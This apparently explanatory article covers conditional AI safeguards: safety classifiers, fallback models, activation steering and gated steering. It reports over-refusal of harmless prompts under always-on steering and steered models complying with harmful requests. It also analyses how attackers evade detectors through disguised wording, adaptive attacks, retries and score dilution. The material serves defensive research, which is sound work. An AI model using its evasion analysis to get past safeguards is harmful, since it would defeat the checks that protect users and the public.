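# Conditional AI safeguards and the detectors that trigger them

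## What is a conditional safeguard, and why not apply it to every input?

A conditional safeguard is a protection on an AI system that acts only when a detector, or trigger, sets it off. The detector scores the text going into the model, the text coming out, or the numbers the model computes in between. If the score is high enough, the safeguard acts, for example by refusing, handing the request to a weaker model, or changing the model's internal state so that the harmful answer does not appear. If the score is low, the user gets the ordinary answer and will probably never notice the check.

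*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a working example of a conditional safeguard in Fable 5, one of Anthropic's Claude language models. Suppose one person asks Fable 5 what the numbers on a blood test mean, and another asks for help with a biological weapon. A smaller AI system, which Anthropic calls a safety classifier, checks both requests. Fable 5 answers the blood test question because the classifier doesn't flag it. When the classifier flags the weapon request, the system sends it to Claude Opus 5, which has less biological capability and so can give a malicious user less help. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

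When Fable 5 first came out, the person with the blood test would probably have been switched to a weaker model too, because Anthropic's classifier was so broad that it blocked almost all biology questions. In August 2026 the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in its own tests. The action was still a switch to a weaker model, so the change for users came entirely from the detector.

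### Where detectors sit and what they set off

A detector on the prompt can stop a request before the model writes anything, but it checks only the request, and a user can split a harmful request into pieces that look innocent. A detector on the output reads the answer as the model writes it, but it can miss a harmful answer whose meaning depends on the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found both weaknesses in an earlier generation of Anthropic's own defences, and they moved to a classifier that reads the output together with its prompt. They also use probes, which are small classifiers that read the model's internal numbers. Probes add almost no computation because the model has to compute those numbers anyway.

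A "prompt" can include much more than what the user typed. According to Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the classifiers review everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory. A document the user has never opened can therefore trigger a fallback.

The action can depend on which detector fired. On the same help page, a flagged biology request to Opus 5.5 falls back to another model, while the system blocks an attempt to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes monitors that pause a task for the user to review, or stop it if the request came through the programming interface. OpenAI also looks for abuse after the fact and refuses a wider range of requests from accounts it rates as higher risk. An alarm can also trigger nothing more than a second check. In the cascade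 that Cunningham and colleagues built, a detector that needs little compute screens all traffic, and one that needs more checks whatever the first flags.

Researchers working on open models, whose weights anyone can download, have tried actions that change the model's internal numbers. Circuit breakers are a kind of training that makes these numbers incoherent when they represent harmful content. Other methods push the model towards a particular kind of answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) pushes it towards offering a constructive alternative instead of a flat refusal. In tests on Llama-3.1, pushing only towards refusal let the least harmful content through but rarely produced an alternative, while pushing only towards alternatives produced many but let the most harmful content through. The method therefore starts by pushing towards refusal and gradually strengthens the push towards an alternative.

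### How steering works

This pushing is called activation steering. A language model processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer represents every word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. In GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, each list has 1,600 numbers. Similar texts tend to produce similar lists, so the difference between two lists can represent a difference in meaning.

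Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, turned this into a simple recipe. They ran the model on the word "Love" and recorded the activations at one layer, did the same with "Hate", and subtracted the second list from the first. The result is a steering vector. Then they gave the model a new prompt, added the vector to its activations at that layer, and let the model carry on as usual. In symbols:

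h′ = h + αv

Here h is the model's list of activations, v is the steering vector, α is a number that sets how strongly the vector is applied, and h′ is the list that the next layer receives. If the list had only two numbers, h = (3, 1), v = (1, −2) and α = 2 would give h′ = (5, −3). Steering does not change the weights, which are the numbers fixed in training. Given the opening "I hate you because", the unsteered model continued with an insult and the steered one with a declaration of love. When a vector for weddings was added at the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained wedding words, compared with about 2% without it.

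A refusal vector works the same way. In *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) took 100 ordinary instructions and attached typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") or compliant answers ("Sure! Let me"). They used the model's activations on those openings to extract the direction that best separates refusing from complying. Adding that direction to a model's activations makes it refuse.

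### What it costs to steer everything

Applying a refusal vector to every input is the simplest way to use it to stop harmful answers, because there is no detector to build or to fool. But the vector is the same for every request, so it pushes the model toward refusing a question about currencies as strongly as a question about weapons.

Lee and colleagues measured the damage on seven open models, using 450 harmful and 500 harmless prompts that had played no part in building the vectors. They ran each model without steering, with the refusal vector on every input, and with gated steering, where the vector goes in only if the activations meet a condition. Two of the models came out like this:

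| Model | Steering | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | None | 45.8% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | Every input | 100.0% | 96.4% |
| Qwen 1.5 (1.8B) | Gated | 90.7% | 2.2% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | None | 19.3% | 1.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Every input | 98.0% | 91.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | Gated | 83.3% | 2.4% |

The small Qwen model refused to name two countries that use the euro when the vector was always on. With the gate, it answered, but wrongly listed the European Union as the first country. Across all seven models, always-on steering caused refusals on 46% to 98.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 1.8% to 6.8% for gated steering.

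Gating also has a drawback, because it lets some harmful requests through. Hermes 2 Pro refused 98% of harmful prompts under constant steering but 83.3% under gated steering. Both runs used the same vector, so the difference comes from prompts where the gate didn't turn steering on and the model complied.

Constant steering does less damage when the steering is weaker or the vector is better made. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a refusal vector to every prompt in Qwen2.5-7B. The share of harmful requests that the model complied with fell from 32.5% to 14.1%, but the share of harmless but sensitive-sounding requests that it answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. They then adjusted the vector to leave harmless prompts alone. Full answers rose to 61.3%, but compliance with harmful requests went back up to 27.5%, which erased nearly three quarters of the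 safety gain. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adjusted vector kept about half of the gain and recovered less than half of the lost answers. On these numbers, a better vector reduces the tradeoff but doesn't replace knowing which prompts to steer.

Applying a safeguard to every input can also make it less effective. *Chain of Risk* (2026) uses 20 steering directions, one for each safety principle, and a gate that picks the relevant ones for each prompt. On a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model, the gated version cut the rate of unsafe responses by 0.45. Applying all 20 directions to every prompt cut it by only 0.05, apparently because the directions interfere with one another.

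### Scoring the detector

Nearly every detector determines whether to trigger a safeguard by comparing a score with a threshold, and fires if the score is above it. Two numbers describe how well this works. Recall is the share of harmful cases on which the detector fires, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless cases on which it fires. If a detector fires on 180 of 200 harmful prompts and 20 of 1,000 harmless ones, its recall is 90% and its false positive rate is 2%.

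Lowering the threshold catches more harm but also affects more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse. Only a detector that better separates harmful from harmless inputs can catch more harm with fewer false alarms. In practice, developers often decide first how many false alarms to accept. In one comparison, Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds so that the system would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how much protection remained. By contrast, Anthropic's biology classifier for Fable 5 deliberately blocks some requests that are very likely harmless, as a safety margin.

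### When helpful steering weakens refusals

Another reason to be careful about steering every input involves vectors unrelated to safety, which developers use to make models more obliging or keep them to a format. *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) examines how these vectors affect a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to give help it is meant to withhold. The paper measures this by the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the harmful result.

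They built one vector for compliance, which is the refusal vector with its sign reversed, and another for answering in JSON, a standard data format. Both were built from harmless examples and worked as intended. Gemma-7B's refusal rate on harmless requests, for instance, fell from 18% to 1%. Then they gave each steered model 400 undisguised harmful requests. Llama-3-8B complied with 2% of them before compliance steering and 38.5% after it. The JSON vector raised Llama-2-7B's compliance from 0% to 11.5%, even though a data format has no obvious bearing on whether to refuse.

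An automated attack that keeps rewording the request succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering, and 88.75% with JSON steering. Two other automated attacks succeeded much less often against the same model (10% and 20% without steering, 20% and 34% with compliance steering), but those figures come from only 50 requests.

Part of the explanation lies in the first few words of the answer. A model usually refuses after opening with an apology and answers after opening with "Sure" or a curly bracket. Xiong and colleagues found that steering changed the model's predictions most at those first words. The other part is geometric. Suppose the model distinguishes harmful from harmless prompts by a weighted sum of its activations, written ⟨w, h⟩, and refuses when the sum crosses a threshold. Steering replaces h with h + αv, so the sum changes by α⟨w,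 v⟩ for every prompt. If that amount is negative and large enough, harmful prompts cross to the harmless side. In a two-dimensional map of one late layer, about 60% of the harmful prompts did so. Such maps distort distances, so the percentage is more an illustration than a measurement. But many probes compute this kind of weighted sum, so steering could also cause a detector that reads later activations to miss harmful prompts.

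The geometric account has independent support. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for various traits on six models and saw attack success rise by as much as 57 percentage points or fall by as much as 50. Under one simple attack, the overlap between the vector and the model's refusal direction accounted for at least 85% of the variation in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest. Vectors that overlapped with the refusal direction made the model more resistant to attacks, but also made it refuse more harmless requests. Removing the overlapping part shrank the effect on attacks by only about 15 to 25% in the larger models, so a single direction can't fully explain the effect.

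Some tests seem to reveal the damage better than others. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. Unlike Xiong and colleagues' models, these still refused plainly worded harmful requests, so a developer who tested only direct requests would have judged them safe. But under jailbreaks, the steered models complied with harmful requests much more often than before steering, even when the steering method was explicitly designed to preserve proper refusals.

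A gate could in principle contain this problem by applying the compliance vector only to prompts that a detector classifies as harmless. The detector's accuracy would then matter even more, because if it misclassified a harmful prompt, the vector would make the model more likely to comply with it.

How easily a prompt evades a detector depends on the attacker. A black-box attacker sees only the model's responses, which is all the access Xiong and colleagues assumed. A white-box attacker can also see the weights and activations, and so can work out how a probe will score a prompt before sending it. Either may be an adaptive attacker, who designs the attack for the particular defence in use instead of trying tricks that worked elsewhere. Even black-box attackers usually learn something about the detector. Anthropic's apps, for example, tell the user when a fallback has happened, which is fair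 to honest users but also informs anyone testing the detector's limits. Anthropic charges for some refused requests, and says it does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

Such an attacker can get past a conditional safeguard in two ways. One is to defeat the action, for example by talking a steered model out of its refusal or getting dangerous help from the weaker model. The other is to find a wording that does not trigger the detector, in which case the action never runs and its effectiveness does not matter.

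## When does the detector set the limit on protection?

The attack success rate is the chance of succeeding undetected plus the chance of succeeding despite being detected. Let r be the chance that the detector fires on the attack, s0 the chance that the attack succeeds when the detector does not fire, and s1 the chance that it succeeds when the detector does fire. Then:

attack success rate = (1 − r)·s0 + r·s1

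Suppose s0 = 0.80 and s1 = 0.02, so the model gives harmful help in 80% of attempts when the safeguard doesn't act and in 2% when it does. With r = 0.95, the detector misses 50 out of 1,000 attempts, and 40 of those succeed. It fires on the other 950, and 19 of those succeed. The total is 59 successes, or 5.9%. With r = 0.10, the detector misses 900 attempts, of which 720 succeed, and 2 of the remaining 100 succeed, for a success rate of 72.2%.

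Now suppose the developer finds an action that always stops the attack once the detector has fired (s1 = 0). At r = 0.95, attack success falls from 5.9% to 4%. At r = 0.10, it falls from 72.2% to 72%. The remaining successes all come from attempts that the detector missed, so attack success cannot fall below (1 − r)·s0 without a better detector or a model that is harder to attack.

These values of s0 and s1 are close to those for Hermes 2 Pro in Lee and colleagues' steering tests. If the prompts the gate missed were otherwise typical, the formula gives a recall of about 81% for the gate, and a perfect refusal vector would have lowered compliance with harmful prompts only from 16.7% to about 15%. The test did not include deliberate attempts to evade the gate.

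The action can be a bigger problem than the detector. In the worked example, most successful attacks come from detector misses until recall reaches about 97.6%. Above that, most come from failures of the action.

### Which inputs to measure recall on

The difference between 5.9% and 72.2% comes entirely from r, which depends on what the attacker sends. If a test set has 1,000 harmful prompts, 950 plainly worded and 50 disguised, a detector that fires on 99% of the plain prompts and 10% of the disguised ones has a recall of about 95%. But an attacker who discovers the disguise will use it every time, so recall against that attacker is 10%. Developers therefore need to know r for the most successful attack someone can find, because an average over ordinary traffic can be far too high.

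Some published figures cover only a known attack. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported that Fable 5's new classifier blocks the jailbreak technique that prompted US export controls "in over 99% of cases". That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques, which an attacker who reads it will try instead.

When the Italian research institute AI4I attacked Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 for *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), the results depended heavily on the choice of attack. Fixed templates succeeded in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts per model. Nearly all the confirmed jailbreaks came from attacks in which another AI model rewrote the prompt after a refusal. A developer who tested only the templates would have concluded that almost nothing gets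 through. These figures reflect all the defenses, including the models' own refusals, so they don't isolate r.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested detectors one at a time on Vicuna-7B, an open model from 2023. A guardrail model, which classifies the main model's inputs and outputs, cut the success rate of one automated attack from 74% to 3%, but it let 19% through against a different attack that had a thirtieth of the search budget. They also tested a probe that, given one harmful and one harmless ordinary prompt, scored the harmful one higher 93% of the time. It blocked none of the attacked prompts, because the attack moved their scores into the harmless range.

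Defences often fail against attacks adapted to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original evaluations had reported attack success near zero. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that adaptive attacks push detectors' recall close to zero. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors only on published jailbreaks, from attackers with no access to the detector, and explicitly excludes adaptive attackers. Recall measured this way is best treated as an upper limit on recall against adaptive attackers.

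Recall can also collapse without an attacker. Xun (2026), in *Located but Not Releasable*, built a gate for a very small model trained on questions about cause and effect. The gate was meant to turn on steering for a kind of problem that the model got wrong. It passed its calibration test, but on new problems it fired on about 7% of the cases that did not need steering and on none of the 2,400 that did. With r = 0, the model with the gate behaved exactly like the unsteered one on those 2,400 cases.

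### What retries do

An attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At a 5.9% chance of success per attempt, an attacker has a slightly better than even chance of succeeding at least once in 12 attempts, and about a 95% chance in 50. A perfect action would lower the chance over 50 attempts only to 87%, while a perfect detector with the original action (s1 = 0.02) would lower it to 64%. To keep it below 5%, the chance per attempt, p, has to be about 0.1% or less. Even with a perfect action, the detector would need a recall of about 99.9% on the attacker's own inputs.

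But attempts are often not independent. Some requests are much easier to get through than others, and someone who has failed 40 times on one request probably has a hard one. Suppose 10% of requests succeed 59% of the time and the other 90% never succeed. The average success rate per attempt is still 5.9%, but after 50 attempts on every request, the attacker has succeeded on only 10% of them.

Tests of prompt injection show the same effect in a milder form. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in material an AI agent reads, such as a web page or an email. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that very strong injections succeeded against Opus 4.5 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. If the attempts had been independent, the success rates would have been about 38% with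 ten and 99% with 100.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, developed a way to predict such curves. They assume that the chance of success varies between requests according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves with two parameters, α and β. For large n, the share of requests on which at least one attempt succeeds is then approximately:

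1 − C·n^(−α)

C is a constant that depends on α and β. The share of requests for which no attempt has succeeded shrinks much more slowly than it would under independence. If the average success rate per attempt is 5.9% and α is 0.4, the exact version of the formula gives a success rate of about 59% after 50 attempts, compared with 95% under independence. Using 100 attempts per request, their best method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler baseline. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini was less successful than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth, so ranking attacks by their single-attempt success rates can give the wrong order. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) also finds that success rates vary between prompts, but its curves do not follow a clean power law, which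 makes long extrapolations less certain.

Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 5 includes a test of how well a detector protects against repeated attacks. An automated attacker had 200 attempts at prompt injection in each of 40 coding scenarios. For the older Opus 4.8, without extended thinking, probes that inspect incoming material cut the share of successful attempts by about three quarters, from 17.4% to 4.1%. But the number of scenarios with at least one successful attempt fell by only about a third, from 38 to 26. If each attempt had an independent 4.1% chance of success, the attacker would have succeeded in essentially all 40 scenarios, so the successes must have clustered in some of them. This clustering helped the defender, but the per-attempt rate still overstates how well the probes protect against an attacker who keeps trying.

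In an earlier test on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking, Anthropic's safeguards for computer use lowered the attacker's success rate on a single attempt from 14.2% to 9.1%. After 200 attempts, the rate was 92.9% with safeguards, no better than the 85.7% without them. Retries helped attackers much less when the single-attempt rate with safeguards was far lower. In Anthropic's browser tests on Opus 4.8 with extended thinking, its strongest safeguards cut the share of successful attempts from 31.5% to 0.08%. With ten attempts per scenario, attacks succeeded in one of 129 scenarios, compared with 81 without safeguards.

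An attacker may also learn from each refusal and use it to improve the next attempt. In AI4I's tests, adaptive attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, and further rewriting added little. Resending an unchanged prompt rarely helps against a detector that always gives the same text the same score.

### When the claim is too strong

The claim that the detector sets the limit works best when undetected attacks usually succeed, detected ones usually fail and the attacker can find inputs that the detector misses. Changing the numbers in the worked example shows what happens otherwise:

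| Situation | r | s0 | s1 | Attack success | With a perfect action | With a perfect detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector catches most attacks | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 5.9% | 4.0% | 2.0% |
| Attacker evades the detector | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 72.2% | 72.0% | 2.0% |
| Model refuses most attacks itself | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Action often fails | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 51.5% | 4.0% | 50.0% |

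A poor detector lets far fewer attacks succeed if the model refuses most of them by itself. Attacks succeed less often against such a model with a detector that catches only 10% of them (4.7%) than against a model that rarely refuses with a detector that catches 95% (5.9%). In an invented example from *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the model refuses 60% of direct attacks, an input filter stops 70% and an output filter stops 50%. Multiplying the failure rates (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) gives an attack success rate of 6%, compared with 40% for the model alone.

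This multiplication assumes that the layers fail independently, and they may not. Alotaibi and Ahmed use an exact formula for two layers that see the same input. If the layers fail with probabilities p1 and p2, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then the chance that both fail is:

p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

Two layers that each fail 10% of the time both fail 1% of the time if their failures are independent, but 5.5% if their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.5. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards, estimates based on testing each one separately were too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. For the same reason, s0 has to be estimated from the attacks the detector misses. If a wording that fools the detector also tends to fool the model, s0 is higher than the model's average failure rate, and the model's refusals add less protection than they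 seem to.

Disguising a question heavily enough to evade the detector can also confuse the model, so that s0 falls along with r. In the worked example, a disguise that lowers r from 0.95 to 0.10 helps the attacker unless it also lowers s0, the share of undetected attempts that produce useful help, from 80% to about 6%. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, saw accuracy fall by as much as 92%, which would be about enough, but Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, measured an average loss of only 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Developers of capable models probably can't count on this effect.

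The retry calculation also assumes that a failed attempt costs nothing. Suppose instead that the attacker loses the account as soon as the detector fires on a failed attack. An attempt then ends the matter if it succeeds (probability p) or if it fails and triggers the detector (probability r·(1 − s1)), while an undetected failure lets the attacker continue. The chance of success before losing the account is:

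p / (p + r·(1 − s1))

At r = 0.95 this is about 6%, however many attempts the attacker had planned. At r = 0.10 it is about 88%, because most attacks succeed before the detector fires. So bans make a good detector much more useful but do little for a poor one. Attackers can open new accounts, so *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) treats bans as adding to the time an attacker needs.

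### When the claim is too weak

If the action often fails after the detector fires, the detector's recall overstates protection. When half of attacks succeed despite detection (s1 = 0.50), a perfect detector would lower attack success only from 51.5% to 50%, while a perfect action would lower it to 4%.

A fallback can fail in this way if the weaker model still gives harmful help. The blogger paddo (2026) writes in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that every successful attack in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model. If so, the successes in those tests came from r·s1, and a better detector would only have sent more requests to the failing model. The harm such a success can do depends on how capable the weaker model is. Anthropic found that Opus 5 with fallback to Opus 4.8 is slightly less aligned on some measures than Opus 5 alone, but it considers the combination safer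 because Opus 4.8 is less capable.

Steering can fail too, even when the gate works. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) uses gated steering to prevent mistakes by AI agents. On a Qwen model, it cut the number of times a simulated overseer had to step in from 65–72 per 200 tasks to 9 or fewer. Two control interventions under the same gate had no effect, so acting at the right time was not enough to produce the improvement. On a Gemma model, however, a control direction meant to capture style worked better than the direction meant to correct the behaviour. The paper recommends putting the effort into the detector and choosing the action by trying several. That is sensible if at least one of the available actions works. In Xun's experiment, even steering every input didn't change the model's behaviour enough, so fixing the gate would not have made the method work.

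## How does gated steering decide when to act?

Gated steering uses one direction in a model's activations to change the answer and another to determine whether to change it. In Conditional Activation Steering (CAST), the method Lee and colleagues used, the refusal vector changes the answer and the condition vector serves as the detector.

### Building the condition vector

Lee and colleagues used another language model to write variations on the harmful requests in Sorry-Bench, which cover 45 categories. This gave them 4,050 harmful prompts, and they matched each with a random everyday instruction from the public Alpaca dataset. In one pair, the harmful prompt asks for a misogynistic insult and the harmless one asks which continent Tunisia is in. They ran the target model on every prompt and, at each layer, averaged the activations over all the words. In Hermes 2 Pro, this turns each prompt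 into a point with 4,096 coordinates at each layer.

Lee and colleagues subtract the average of all the points, then compute the first principal component, which is the direction along which the points are most spread out. This is the condition vector. If the harmful prompts form one cluster and the harmless prompts another, this direction will usually run from one cluster to the other. But the calculation doesn't use the labels, and the two sets also differ in topic and tone, so the vector can pick up differences that have little to do with harm.

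### Scoring a prompt

When a new prompt arrives, CAST compares its activations h with the condition vector c at one layer. The score is the cosine similarity between h and the part of h that lies along c, which simplifies to:

score = |⟨c, h⟩| / (‖c‖·‖h‖)

Here ⟨c, h⟩ is the sum of the products of matching coordinates, and ‖h‖ is the length of h. The score is 1 if h lies entirely along c and 0 if the two are at right angles. In practice, Lee and colleagues pass the projected numbers through a squashing function (tanh) to make the gate more predictable.

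Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with c = (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.6. A prompt with activations (4, 3) has length 5, so it scores 4/5 = 0.80 and the gate fires. A prompt with activations (4, 6) has a length of about 7.2, so it scores about 0.55 and the gate does not fire. Both prompts have the same first coordinate, which is the only one in the direction of c, but the second prompt scores lower because its larger second coordinate increases the length that the score is divided by.

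A cosine gate therefore measures the share of the activations that lies along the condition vector, and additional components in other directions can lower that share. A gate that applied a threshold of 3 to the first coordinate would have detected both prompts.

This is harder to exploit in a real model. Most attackers can choose only the words, and changing them shifts thousands of coordinates, including those the gate measures. The new wording may also change the request or confuse the model. Most language models rescale the activations before each layer uses them, so a harmful signal that makes up a smaller share of the activations may also have less effect on the answer. The example shows that evasion is possible, but not how hard it is to find a prompt that works.

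### Choosing the layer and threshold

Lee and colleagues choose the gate's settings by grid search. They try many combinations of layer, threshold and direction of comparison (above or below), and keep the one with the highest F1 score on the training prompts. F1 combines recall with precision, which is the share of firings that are correct:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best settings vary a lot between models. On Zephyr, the gate fires if the score at layer 2 is above 0.558. On Hermes 2 Pro, it fires if the score at layer 7 is below 0.048, because at that layer harmful prompts line up less with the condition vector than harmless ones do. A trick that lowers the score would evade the gate on Zephyr and set off the one on Hermes 2 Pro.

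Half of the training prompts are harmful, so F1 is higher than it would be if harmful prompts were rare. A gate with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate has a precision of about 98% on such a set. If only one prompt in 1,000 were harmful, about 96% of the prompts that triggered the gate would be harmless. A developer who expects ordinary traffic would probably want a stricter threshold than the one that maximises F1.

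Once the gate fires, CAST adds the refusal vector at later layers (15 and 17 to 24 in Hermes 2 Pro) for every word of the answer. CAST checks the condition only once, while the model reads the prompt, so harmful content that first appears in the answer cannot turn the steering on.

### Combining and reversing conditions

A developer can use several condition vectors together. Lee and colleagues built one for each of five topics (sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health advice) by having GPT-4o rewrite 1,300 everyday instructions to fit each topic. An OR-rule makes the model refuse if any of the chosen gates fires. Each extra gate can catch more harm but also adds false alarms. If five gates each fired independently on 2% of harmless prompts, the combined rule would fire on 9.6% of them.

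Reversing the comparison makes a gate fire on everything outside one topic, so a health assistant can refuse whatever doesn't look like a health question. The method also worked on four topics that Lee and colleagues had left out of the training data, including gambling and malware, because the gate only has to recognise the permitted topic. It worked better when the permitted topic was very different from the others, such as hate speech, than when it was less distinct, such as legal opinions.

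A reversed gate should also be harder to evade with strange wording, since an attacker has to make the request look like the permitted topic. But the model becomes useless for any other topic, so a reversed gate suits a specialised assistant much better than a general one.

### How CAST does on harder prompts

In Lee and colleagues' main test, CAST did roughly as well as safety training. With CAST, the small Qwen 1.5 refused 90.7% of the harmful prompts and 2.2% of the harmless ones, while Hermes 2 Pro refused 83.3% and 2.4%. The 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, whose developers trained it to refuse harmful prompts, refused 88.4% and 3%.

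This was a fairly easy test. The harmful prompts came from Sorry-Bench, which Lee and colleagues had also used to generate the training prompts. They counted as a refusal any answer containing a word such as "harmful", "illegal" or "consequences", so they may have included some answers that actually helped. Neither the main tests nor the appendices include jailbreaks or attacks adapted to the gate.

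Two other teams have tested CAST on jailbreaks and got very different results. Zhao, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested it against seven published kinds of attack in *AdaSteer*. CAST stopped 63% of the attacks on Llama-3.1, 42% on Qwen2.5 and 34% on Gemma-2. Qwen2.5 and Gemma-2 already stopped 41% and 30% without steering, so CAST added little. On all three models, it stopped none of the requests written in cipher. Zhao and colleagues say CAST misses jailbreaks because it separates plainly harmful prompts from harmless ones, and jailbreaks resemble the harmless ones.

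Sheng, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaSteer*, tested CAST on a similar set of attacks and found that it stopped 67% to 81% of them. But with their version of CAST, the three models scored zero on two sets of maths problems, compared with 44% to 96% without steering. They think the gate mistook the maths for harmful prompts. If so, it may have fired on many kinds of unfamiliar prompt, which would explain some of its success against jailbreaks. CAST's results seem to depend heavily on who sets it up and with what data.

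### Does a graded response remove the detector?

CAST's gate is a switch, so a prompt just below the threshold gets no steering at all. Sheng and colleagues' own method, AlphaSteer, has no such threshold. It calculates the push from the activations themselves:

h′ = h + λΔh

Here Δ is a learned matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another, and λ sets the overall strength. The aim is for Δh to be close to zero for harmless prompts and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

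Sheng and colleagues construct Δ in two steps. First they collect activations from many harmless prompts and find the directions in which those activations have almost no component, called the null space. A large sample usually leaves no direction completely empty, so the method treats a chosen share of the weakest directions as the null space. Restricting Δ to these directions ensures that the sampled harmless prompts produce almost no push. Then they fit Δ so that the activations of harmful prompts produce r, with a penalty that keeps the matrix from fitting the examples too closely.

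Because every harmful example has the same target, r, the solution has a simpler form than the matrix suggests:

Δh = ⟨w, h⟩·r

where w is a single vector that depends on the training prompts. Sheng and colleagues don't present it this way, but it follows from their formula. The weighted sum ⟨w, h⟩ is the same calculation that a simple probe performs. AlphaSteer therefore still has a detector, and uses the detector's score to set the strength of the steering.

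In the two-number example, suppose all harmless prompts have activations of the form (0, y). AlphaSteer could then use ⟨w, h⟩ = x/4, where x is the first coordinate. The prompt at (4, 3) gets the full refusal vector, and so does the one at (4, 6), which the cosine gate missed. A harmless prompt at (0, 6) gets no steering. But a harmful prompt at (1, 6) gets only a quarter of the vector, which may not be enough to make the model refuse. The score can also be negative, in which case the formula steers the model away from refusal.

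In Sheng and colleagues' tests, AlphaSteer stopped 92% to 98% of jailbreaks, and the models' scores on the maths problems stayed within three points of their unsteered scores. Adding the refusal vector to every prompt stopped nearly all the jailbreaks, but Llama-3.1 then answered only 4% of a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, compared with 91.2% under AlphaSteer.

AdaSteer, Zhao and colleagues' method, uses two scores and two pushes:

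h′ = h + λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂

The vector v₁ pushes the model towards refusal, and v₂ pushes it towards compliance. The strength of v₁, called λ₁, depends on where the prompt lies along a direction that separates harmful requests the model refused from harmful requests it answered. λ₁ grows as the prompt lies further from the refused requests. The strength of v₂, called λ₂, depends on a second direction that separates harmless requests from harmful ones the model answered, and it grows as the prompt looks safer. Zhao and colleagues fit a straight line for each strength and limit its range at both ends, because extreme values can make the output incoherent.

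Much of the detection depends on the second score. On Llama-3.1, the average refusal strength was nearly the same for ordinary harmless prompts (0.09) and prompts from one automated attack (0.08), but the average compliance strength was 0.22 for the harmless prompts and 0.01 for the attack. AdaSteer stopped 86% to 92% of jailbreaks on the three models. Without the compliance push, Llama-3.1 fully answered 74% of safe but alarming-sounding questions, down from 98%. But the push also creates a risk, because it steers the model towards answering harmful prompts that score as safe.

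*The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a method called activation capping, which doesn't try to detect harm. It uses a direction v that measures how far the model is acting as its usual assistant, as opposed to some other character. If the activations fall below a floor τ along this direction, capping raises them to the floor. Otherwise it leaves them alone. With v scaled to length 1, this amounts to:

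h′ = h + max(0, τ − ⟨v, h⟩)·v

Capping acts only when an activation's component along a direction v is below a floor τ, and it then raises that component to τ. With v = (1, 0) and τ = 3, the activation (4, 6) stays the same and (1, 6) becomes (3, 6). In practice, the floor is the 25th percentile of this component across 912,000 sampled responses, some from the usual assistant and some from other characters. That value is also about the average for the usual assistant. Capping has to run at several layers at once to have a useful effect.

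Capping measures the same quantity that it changes, which makes evasion less useful to some attackers. If an attack works by drawing the model into another character, a prompt that keeps the measurement above the floor has failed to do that. But capping does nothing if the model would give the harmful answer in its usual character.

The floor also has to suit the conversations it is applied to. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that floors set on English text do not transfer to other languages. If ordinary activations in a language lie below the English floor, capping will alter harmless conversations, and if they lie far above it, the model can drift further before capping starts.

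### An independent comparison

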